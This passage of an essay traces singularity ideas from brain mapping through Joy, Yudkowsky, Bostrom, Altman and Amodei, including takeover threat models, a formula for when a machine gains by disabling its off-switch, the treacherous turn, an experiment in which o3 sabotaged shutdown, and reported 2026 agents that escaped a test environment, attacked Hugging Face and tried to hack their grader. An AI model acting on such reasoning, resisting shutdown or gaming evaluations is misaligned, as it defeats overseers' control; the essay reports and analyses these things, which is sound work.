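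| Map of a fruit fly's brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 1 in 620,000 |
| Map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | about 84,000 | 1 in a million |
| Simulation of a mouse's cortex, 2025 | about 9 million | 1 in 9,600 |

A map of a brain's wiring may be of little use without other information. Biologists have known the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons for forty years, but still nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts, how the cells change with experience, or what the chemicals that drift between them do.

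The fly is the most impressive case. In October 2024 the international FlyWire group published a map of the whole brain of an adult female, with more than 50 million connections. That month Philip Shiu and colleagues described a computer model based on the map. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested, even though the model's neurons were very simple and all followed the same rule. The model could not learn, and it left out hormones and most other chemical signals.

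In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems released a video in which a version of this model drove a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The company presented this as a whole-brain emulation with a body. But the FlyWire map covers only the brain, and the nerve cord in a fly's body controls the detailed movements of its legs, so other software had to handle those. The result is an advance on a brain model with no body, but it is not an upload of a particular fly, because the model contains nothing the fly had learned except what shows in the wiring.

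The mouse project, MICrONS, comes closer to what uploading requires because it recorded neural activity as well as structure. Researchers showed a mouse video clips while recording about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then sliced and imaged the same tissue, a piece roughly the size of a grain of sand, and in April 2025 published a map with about 523 million connections. The tissue receives most of its signals from parts of the brain outside the map, so simulating it alone could not produce a mind, or even a complete sense of sight.

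The largest number in the table comes from a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with 26 billion connections, that a Japanese and American team presented in November 2025. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Nobody had mapped those connections in any one mouse. The team generated them from statistics about how such cells usually connect, so the model represents mice in general. That may be ideal for studying epilepsy, but an upload would have to reproduce the brain of a particular individual.

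Brain mapping has sped up greatly, but the largest complete map is still far smaller than a human one would be. From the worm in 1986 to the fly in 2024, the largest complete map grew about 460-fold, doubling every 4.3 years. A human map needs another 19 doublings, or about 83 years at that pace. This projection rests on only two data points, and automated methods are improving quickly. Still, in 2005 Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading. To meet it, researchers starting from the fly map would have to double its size about every nine months.

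The amount of storage needed also shows how far off uploading is. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole brain has about 1.2 million times that volume, so its images would take up about 1.7 million petabytes. All these methods also start by slicing dead tissue. No existing technology could read a living brain layer by layer, as Moravec's surgeon does, let alone take over a layer's function.

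### Where the promises stand in 2026

Longevity escape velocity is behind Kurzweil's own schedule. His first bridge is mostly ordinary preventive medicine, which helps people live longer, but not indefinitely. The second is largely untested, since hardly any treatment aimed at ageing itself has been through a large human trial. The third has no working device to test. AI may speed up the search for drugs, but researchers would still have to wait to find out whether they lengthened people's lives.

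The predicted date for uploading has not yet passed, but the preparatory work is well behind where it needs to be to meet that date. Critics who call uploading and life extension wishful thinking have a point about the predicted dates. Their criticism is weaker against gradual replacement, because Chalmers's argument about it deserves an answer whatever motives people have for liking it.

Whether people live to 150 would eventually show whether life extension works, but no similar test would show whether a person survives uploading. A faithful upload would say it had survived whether or not the original person had. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did, hardly anyone will still believe that the process kills. He is probably right about what people would believe, but their agreement would not show that anyone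 had survived, because friends who then uploaded would also say they had survived in either case.

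## Bill Joy and Eliezer Yudkowsky: from enthusiasm to warning

Kurzweil and Moravec convinced some technologists that superhuman machines were coming, but not that the outcome would be good. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, spent twenty-five years improving computers and networks before he began to fear what they made possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out as a teenager to bring about the singularity as soon as he could and now campaigns to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

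### How Kurzweil and Moravec alarmed Joy

In the autumn of 1998 Joy was sitting in a hotel bar with John Searle when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said that robots could not be conscious. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) recalled that he had always regarded sentient robots as science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was calling them a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published, and reading it made Joy more uneasy.

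One passage in the book troubled Joy most. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complicated for humans, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This can happen without anyone surrendering power or any machine seizing it. If a small elite keeps control instead, it no longer needs other people's labour and may kill them, let them die out or keep them contented like domestic animals. On the next page Joy found that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. Butler had made much the same point about dependence in 1863.

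Joy found more support in Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec recalled that when North and South America joined, placental mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he wrote, competing robot industries would do the same to humans by driving up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He expected taxes on the robots to delay this, perhaps for a long time.

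Joy accepted most of this forecast, expecting that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. But Moravec's argument from inheritance did not persuade him, because he thought robots "would in no sense be our children". Struggling throughout his career to make software reliable had also led him to conclude that people overestimate their ability to design things. He noted that even Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy may have put the odds at a similar level, but unlike Kurzweil he did not find them acceptable.

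### Why replication seemed different

Joy grouped the dangerous technologies as genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A bomb explodes only once, he argued, but an engineered germ or a tiny self-copying machine can multiply into billions. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of a small group or one angry person. Governments had built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, so inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous research from ordinary business.

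Joy's three technologies have since developed very differently. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not happened. Nanotechnologists also worried about "gray goo", escaped self-replicating machines that would consume all living things. Eric Drexler had described that danger in the 1980s, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that could survive in the wild.

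Biology has come closer to what Joy feared. In 2002 researchers in New York State made live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. But they were trained virologists with a laboratory, so it is still an exaggeration to claim that knowledge alone is enough.

In robotics, Joy may have focused on the wrong kind of replication. He imagined robots building robots, and regarded copying in a computer network as a nuisance that at worst disables machines. Such copying would matter much more if a program could do an expert's work, because its owner could add a thousand more experts as soon as there were computers to run them.

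### Giving up some knowledge

Joy rejected two ways of living with the danger. Defensive shields might be as harmful as the things they were meant to stop. Drexler's proposed immune system of nanomachines, for example, might attack the biosphere it was protecting. Escaping into space would leave most people behind. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", or limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

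Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by an international convention in 1972. American officials had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time, since inspectors would need access to private companies on an unprecedented scale. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

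The precedent supports only part of Joy's case. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention had no inspection system that might have caught it. Joy could reply that the United States was still safer because it had not developed weapons that others might steal, but that restraint does not protect people from a country that cheats.

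A more recent case is closer to what he wanted. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror bacteria", which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and might evade immune systems. Some of the scientists had been working towards such organisms. However, the group proposed giving up only one kind of organism rather than a whole field.

### Kurzweil's reply

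That difference of scale was Kurzweil's main disagreement with Joy. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) took the dangers seriously and said he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought them impossible. But he argued that abandoning a broad field would mean telling millions of people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. He also thought the attempt would fail because research would go underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

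He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline against nanotechnologists building devices that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a design in which every replicator has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so it cannot copy itself without permission.

Kurzweil was somewhat reassured by computer viruses, because he thought the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. He argued that deadlier replicators would provoke a much stronger defence. But an owner can restore a computer from a backup, while a defence against a lethal germ has to arrive before people die. Scientists designed a covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in early 2020, yet millions of people died before they could get a dose.

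Kurzweil's point about lives can be quantified by assuming, very generously, that the research would end all death. Each year of delay would then mean about 60 million deaths, or about 0.7 per cent of a population of a little over eight billion. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. That should seem a small reduction to someone who shares Kurzweil's view that the odds of survival are only somewhat better than even. His case therefore depends mostly on his other claim, that relinquishment would not make anyone safer.

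Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that anyone could choose in advance which technologies to forgo. In MIT Technology Review, he also denied that faster chips would produce smarter machines: "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." This was a fair criticism of anyone who inferred intelligence from speed alone, but faster chips later allowed engineers to train much larger neural networks, which became more capable.

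### What Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked society. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) wrote that he saw a juggernaut without controls because he was looking only at the technology. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours of damaged reactors greatly slowed the industry. Brown and Duguid complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

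Brown and Duguid (2001) developed the argument the next year in *Don't Count Society Out*. They compared Joy to the economist Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. They added that Malthus's mistake helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor, and that an exaggerated threat might now lead governments to sacrifice civil liberties.

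They also pointed out that nothing replicates in isolation. A bacterium that divided unchecked every twenty minutes would have descendants that outweighed the Earth in less than two days. Bacteria have had more than three billion years to do this and have always run out of food or room. This is a strong argument against fears of gray goo, but a weaker one against fears of an engineered disease, which could kill a large part of humanity without filling the world.

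Their best example of society slowing a technology was genetically modified food. Within about a year, protests and boycotts had turned an apparently unstoppable industry into one that a supporter pronounced dead. But the industry recovered, and more than 90 per cent of the maize and soybeans that American farmers plant today are genetically engineered, while farmers in the European Union grow very little of the engineered varieties. Society did shape the technology, but differently in different places, and such uneven control would not protect against a technology that needs to escape only once to do its harm.

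Brown and Duguid's arguments about robots were their least successful. They thought machines would lack common sense for a long time because machines could not learn in any significant way. They also thought artificial life would remain a metaphor until it could, among other things, enter a debate or take a class. Neural networks turned out to learn well, and a chatbot can now argue either side of a debate.

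Joy's essay might also be one of the "self-unfulfilling prophecies" that Brown and Duguid described, warnings that prompt people to prevent what they predict. This defence of society relies partly on such warnings to restrain technology, so it gives no reason to tell people like Joy to calm down.

### Yudkowsky's race

In the year that Joy asked technologists to stop, Yudkowsky was planning to speed up progress towards the singularity. He had read in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* that history would reach a singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled agreeing at once and deciding to devote his life to it. Within months, aged 17, he published "Staring into the Singularity". In its opening lines, quoted in the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, he asks what happens to the doubling of computer speed once computers do the research. In the announcement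 in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it could "decide what to do next". He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. A superhuman mind might prevent that if it arrived in time. Joy shared Yudkowsky's fear but drew the opposite conclusion from it.

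In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to carry out his plan. In it, he hoped for rich backers in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. He wrote that his allies should oppose any attempt to regulate AI, or evade the regulations if they passed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

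Yudkowsky told his readers he assumed they already knew why a singularity was desirable. His own reason was that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He argued that if some things are truly right, a superintelligence will discover them and therefore do them. But doing them does not follow from discovering them, since a mind may know what people consider right and have no wish to do it.

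### Why he changed his mind

Yudkowsky took several years to see the gap. He began working full-time on AI morality in 2000, but in 2001 he still saw giving an AI friendly goals as a fallback in case there was no true morality for it to find. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an essay of September 2008, he accused his younger self of "fighting a rearguard action against the truth". Each time he found a flaw, he had patched the old plan and found new reasons for it, without ever saying he had been wrong.

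According to a summary in LessWrong's series Rerunning the Sequences, Yudkowsky recognised the mistake when he pictured an optimisation process, by which he meant anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Two such processes could be equally powerful and know the same facts, while one tried to increase whatever the other tried to reduce. Intelligence alone therefore could not guarantee a good result.

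Yudkowsky wrote this account years later and admitted in it that "Memory fades". But his writings of 1996 and 2000 confirm where he started, and the institute did turn to the problem of safe goals in about 2003. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later described its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute gave up the word "singularity" along with its annual conference, which another organisation had bought, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

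Good's later fear of extinction was based on competition between countries. Yudkowsky's new worry was about the goals a machine would have, and it would remain even if the only team building such a machine were careful.

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

Yudkowsky thought a machine with strange goals was unlikely to be harmless, even if those goals had nothing to do with people, because nearly any goal gives a machine reason to seek the same few things. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems needs computers and electricity, while one whose goal is to make steel needs ore and electricity, and both can do more with more of these resources. Each must also keep running and keep its current goal, since it will not achieve that goal if people switch it off or reprogram it.

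A small calculation shows when such a machine would resist. Suppose it expects people to switch it off, with probability q, before it finishes its task. If it accepts this, it finishes with probability 1 − q. If it tries to disable the switch, it succeeds with probability s and then finishes, but if it fails, people certainly switch it off. It does better by resisting when

s > 1 − q

The goal does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same whether the goal concerns theorems or steel. When q is 0.1, the machine gains by resisting only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. A weak machine should therefore cooperate, while a much more powerful one with the same goal should not.

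The calculation assumes a machine that plans ahead and whose only goal is to finish its task. A machine whose main goal was to do what its operators asked, including stopping, would have no reason to resist. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks nobody knows how to build one that would keep that goal as it grew more intelligent.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave these ideas academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky's work on the intelligence explosion influenced the book, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as survival, resources and better technology. The AI researcher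 Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips.

Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to win. The inequality predicts this as s rises, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals.

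Bostrom modelled the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. If the machine does most of this work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if the difficulty stays constant and slower if it rises, as in the cases of Good's argument where φ is below 1. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff fairly likely and expected it to leave one project far ahead of all others, so that a single mistake about the machine's goals could decide everyone's future.

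The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. To show that engineers would probably build one with such goals, Bostrom also had to argue that human values are complicated and hard to specify. A machine told to make people smile, for instance, might paralyse their faces into grins. This part of the book has aged least well, because language models have learned from human writing what people usually mean, and no chatbot interprets a request for smiles that way.

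Yudkowsky replies that he always expected a superintelligence to understand what people mean, and that the difficulty is making it care. This is consistent with his change of mind, since his error in 2000 was to infer a superintelligence's motives from its knowledge. But the reply does not fully answer the objection, because developers also train their models to act on what they understand.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had raised a different objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He asked why anyone would build an AI that pursues goals at all, when a "tool" could work out an answer and display it, as a mapping program shows a route without driving the car. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, conceded many of Karnofsky's complaints, especially about its past competence. He considered the point about tools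 mistaken but admitted that the institute had never answered it clearly in writing. The best answer since then is that customers will pay more for a program that books a flight than for one that lists the options, and AI companies now sell such agents. Karnofsky later came to regard advanced AI as a major risk.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, put the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is almost a summary. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding, every human being will die. Their argument has four steps:

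1. Engineers do not design a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they cannot read off what it wants.
2. Training for one thing produces a taste for something else. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and their descendants invented contraception and sweeteners without calories.
3. A superintelligence with odd tastes would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive. It need not hate anyone.
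4. People would lose the fight.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they do not know how the machine would win. Someone who plays chess against the best program cannot predict its moves but can predict who will lose. Yudkowsky had once used the unpredictability of such moves to explain the event-horizon view, and in 1996 he thought it futile to discuss life after the singularity. He had to give up the idea that nobody could say anything about the outcome before he could warn people about it.

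William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, disputed the second step because AI developers, unlike evolution, can to some extent look ahead, choose their examples and inspect the brain they are shaping. He also thought that a machine with somewhat wrong goals might not try to take over, particularly if its makers had made it averse to risk. Such a machine might prefer a modest share guaranteed by people over a gamble on having everything. In terms of the inequality, it would try to take over only if its chance of success were well above 1 − q.

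Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues answer that choosing how to train an AI does not guarantee the result. Soares points to chatbots that encouraged users in delusions or thoughts of suicide, which no company intended. These cases do show that training can have unintended results, but the companies also noticed the failure and corrected it in later versions, which is how engineers usually make things safe.

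So the dispute is about whether there will be time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. People can study and improve an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but they get no second chance with the first one that is strong enough. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, thought this argument needed a sudden jump in ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares had not argued for. If AI improves gradually, each system differs little from the one before, and researchers can learn from its mistakes. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, replied that the argument does not need a jump, because even with gradual progress there is a first AI that could defeat humanity.

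Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove the danger, but it does weaken the comparison with a space probe. If the last hundred systems before the dangerous one were slightly weaker and well understood, we would have a much better idea of what to expect from the next. The authors' best response is the treacherous turn, since a machine that was waiting for its chance would make those earlier results misleading.

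Experiments give these warnings some support. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Even when told explicitly to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems. This suggests that unclear instructions caused the sabotage, rather than a settled goal of self-preservation, but an operator who words an order badly may still get much the same result.

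Even sympathetic readers need not share the title's certainty that "everyone dies". If someone gives each of the four steps a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has only about a 66 per cent chance of being true. That would still justify drastic action.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring, and countries would be ready to enforce it by bombing data centres. This goes much further than the slower pace that some heads of AI companies have since called for, and amounts to Joy's relinquishment on a global scale. It is more practical than Joy's version in one respect. He feared technologies that needed no rare materials, whereas training a leading AI system takes enormous numbers of chips that very few companies can make. Better algorithms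 would gradually remove this advantage, so Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient.

### The futures they still hoped for

Neither Joy nor Yudkowsky thought disaster was inevitable. Joy had once felt calm about the future after reading Drexler, who promised cheap goods and cures for almost every disease. In 2000 he still expected the new technologies to offer longer and better lives, and he remained hopeful because people care so much about one another. But he wanted those benefits without robots replacing humanity, and he suspected that near-immortality was the wrong utopia even if people could achieve it safely.

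Yudkowsky never stopped wanting a good singularity. In January 2002, his *Singularity Fun Theory* addressed worries about life after one, such as whether people who live for ever would have to alter their minds to enjoy a thousand years of carving table legs. He thought they could have real fun without that. He still believes that a superintelligence with the right goals could give humanity an excellent future, but he objects to building one before anyone knows how to give it those goals. In 2023 he said he did not expect researchers to solve this problem within a few years, and put his hope in making humans more intelligent first. Vinge had called this approach intelligence amplification, and one of the two web pages Yudkowsky announced in 1996 was a guide to it.

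## Sam Altman and Dario Amodei: both narratives from the heads of AI companies

Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic run two of the companies trying to build one. Both have written that superintelligence could destroy humanity or make human life far better, and neither has settled permanently on either narrative.

### Altman's threat and his merger

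In February 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, Altman published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely but would probably leave survivors, while a machine might kill everyone. Like Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* he recommended, he thought the machine might wipe people out while pursuing an unrelated goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm.

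Altman also wrote that if humans stop being the fittest species, they may disappear, and that in a sense this would be evolution working as designed. Moravec had found this idea consoling, but Altman wrote that, as a human programmed to survive and reproduce, he felt we should fight it. The second part of the post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, argued for regulation, ten months before he helped found OpenAI.

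In *The Merge* (2017), Altman predicted that people would build superhuman AI and connect brains to machines unless they destroyed themselves first. He expected conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant, so he saw merging with the machines as a possible way out and "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. He believed the merger had already begun, with phones directing what people did and social media feeds determining how they felt.

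The argument needs a closer merger than Altman's examples provide. He wrote that people might put electrodes in their brains or all become very close friends with a chatbot. Electrodes might one day give a person and a machine the same goals, but friends can still have different ones. Altman also admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do, which sounds more like losing a conflict with a machine than avoiding one.

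Some critics regard even a successful merger as the end of humanity. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reads the post that way, and The Nation (2026) contrasts the post with Altman's more recent promise to build tools that help people, "not entities to replace them". As with Kurzweil, whether the merger would end humanity depends on whether a merged person still counts as human. Altman has not dropped the idea, and has since helped to found Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers.

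### A singularity that people get used to

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that it was much less weird than one would expect. He expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do tasks in the real world in 2027. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would be getting rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never have afforded.

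The merger plays a much smaller role in this essay. In 2017 Altman described it as a way humans might avoid being replaced, but in the 2025 essay most people carry on much as before, while some "probably decide to 'plug in'". The essay does not mention extinction. Altman still wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems would reliably act on what people really want over the long term, before companies made superintelligence cheap and widely available. But his example of a misaligned system was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling.

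Altman presented the singularity as ordinary partly because people quickly get used to new abilities. They are amazed that a program can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He also argued that exponential growth looks vertical ahead and flat behind from every point on the curve, so living through it should feel "impressive but manageable". Kelly had used the same property to argue that an exponential has no singularity at all.

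Even steady progress can be too fast for people to manage. Altman imagined AI helping researchers to do a decade's work in a year, or even in a month. At a decade a month, science would advance by 240 years in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law. His example of successful adaptation, the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, took generations. Getting used to each step also has a drawback, because people may not notice the one after which they can no longer switch the machines off, which was the danger that had troubled Joy.

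The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was reassuring readers about something that will go badly by default. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described Altman's essay as arguing that AI is all upside. This is slightly unfair, since Altman did mention lost jobs and unsolved safety problems, though far more briefly than the benefits.

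Altman was still warning about AI in May 2023, when he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Bove, 2023). In July 2026, he announced that the singularity had arrived and said he expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a closed test environment. They had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to cheat on an evaluation.

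*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who denied that the attack proved Altman right. The agents were still pursuing a task that people had set, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson is right that this was not an independent intelligence. But his test for a singularity includes losing control of the AI, so finding out that a system had passed it would come too late to be of much use.

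### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei started out as a biologist, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mainly about what AI could do for medicine. He asked readers to imagine millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

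Amodei did not think a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would transform the world in seconds or days, which he called "the Singularity". Cells take time to divide, experiments need equipment, and people and laws can slow change. He therefore asked how much extra intelligence helps when these other factors limit progress.

Amodei estimated that AI could speed up progress in biology about tenfold. He argued that much of the progress in the field comes from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that open up whole new areas. He suggested that more talent would produce more of them, because the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many discoveries also come years later than they could have. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR gene editing, but took about 25 more years to see how they could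 use them. At ten times the speed, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into 5 to 10, which Amodei called the "compressed 21st century". Kurzweil had predicted 20,000 years of progress across all technology in the 21st century, so Amodei's forecast is modest by the standards of the subject.

Amodei expected the compressed century to bring cures for most cancers and an end to nearly all infectious disease, and thought it might double the human lifespan to 150. Life expectancy had risen from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he considered another doubling on trend. This is the weakest of his calculations, since the first doubling came largely from fewer children dying and the rise has since slowed. He was more persuasive in arguing that a reliable measure of biological ageing would speed up trials, though existing ageing clocks remain unproven.

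The factor of ten also applies more clearly to discovering treatments than to delivering them. If a treatment takes ten years to get from the laboratory to patients, a decade of very fast discovery ends with many promising drugs still in development and few cures. Amodei replied that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, and that regulators approved covid vaccines in under a year. But the results of those trials came quickly because many of the volunteers would have caught covid within months. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia have to wait much longer for people to develop the disease.

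In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In 2024 he had counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI, so counting them from the present implies that he thinks such AI is now close.

### From benefits to brakes

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explained that he had written about the benefits of AI first because people needed something inspiring to fight for. He now turned to the dangers, which he compared to a rite of passage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough for it. Amodei also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz thought this caricatured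 people who were simply more worried than Amodei.

In September he went further and called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", going after targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

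1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law might stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

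Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban would only give someone else the advantage. Amodei's evaluators are an answer to that argument, since companies have less to fear from an agreement if someone inside each of them would notice a breach. Amodei said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from, and he thought "an extra year or two" of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

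Altman agreed within a day or so. In a reply quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would fall well short of the slower progress Amodei was asking for, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

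Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as a scheme to hold China back. Later that month, however, the White House brokered a voluntary accord that recommended steps similar to Amodei's first.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Anthropic would meanwhile impose a small limit on itself by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days.

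In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought the 14-day wait in Amodei's experiment was. He assumed, optimistically, that six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said was needed. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the law Amodei wants, would add 12 to 18 months, which might be enough by his own standard. Amodei did call the experiment a first small step and said the wait could grow.

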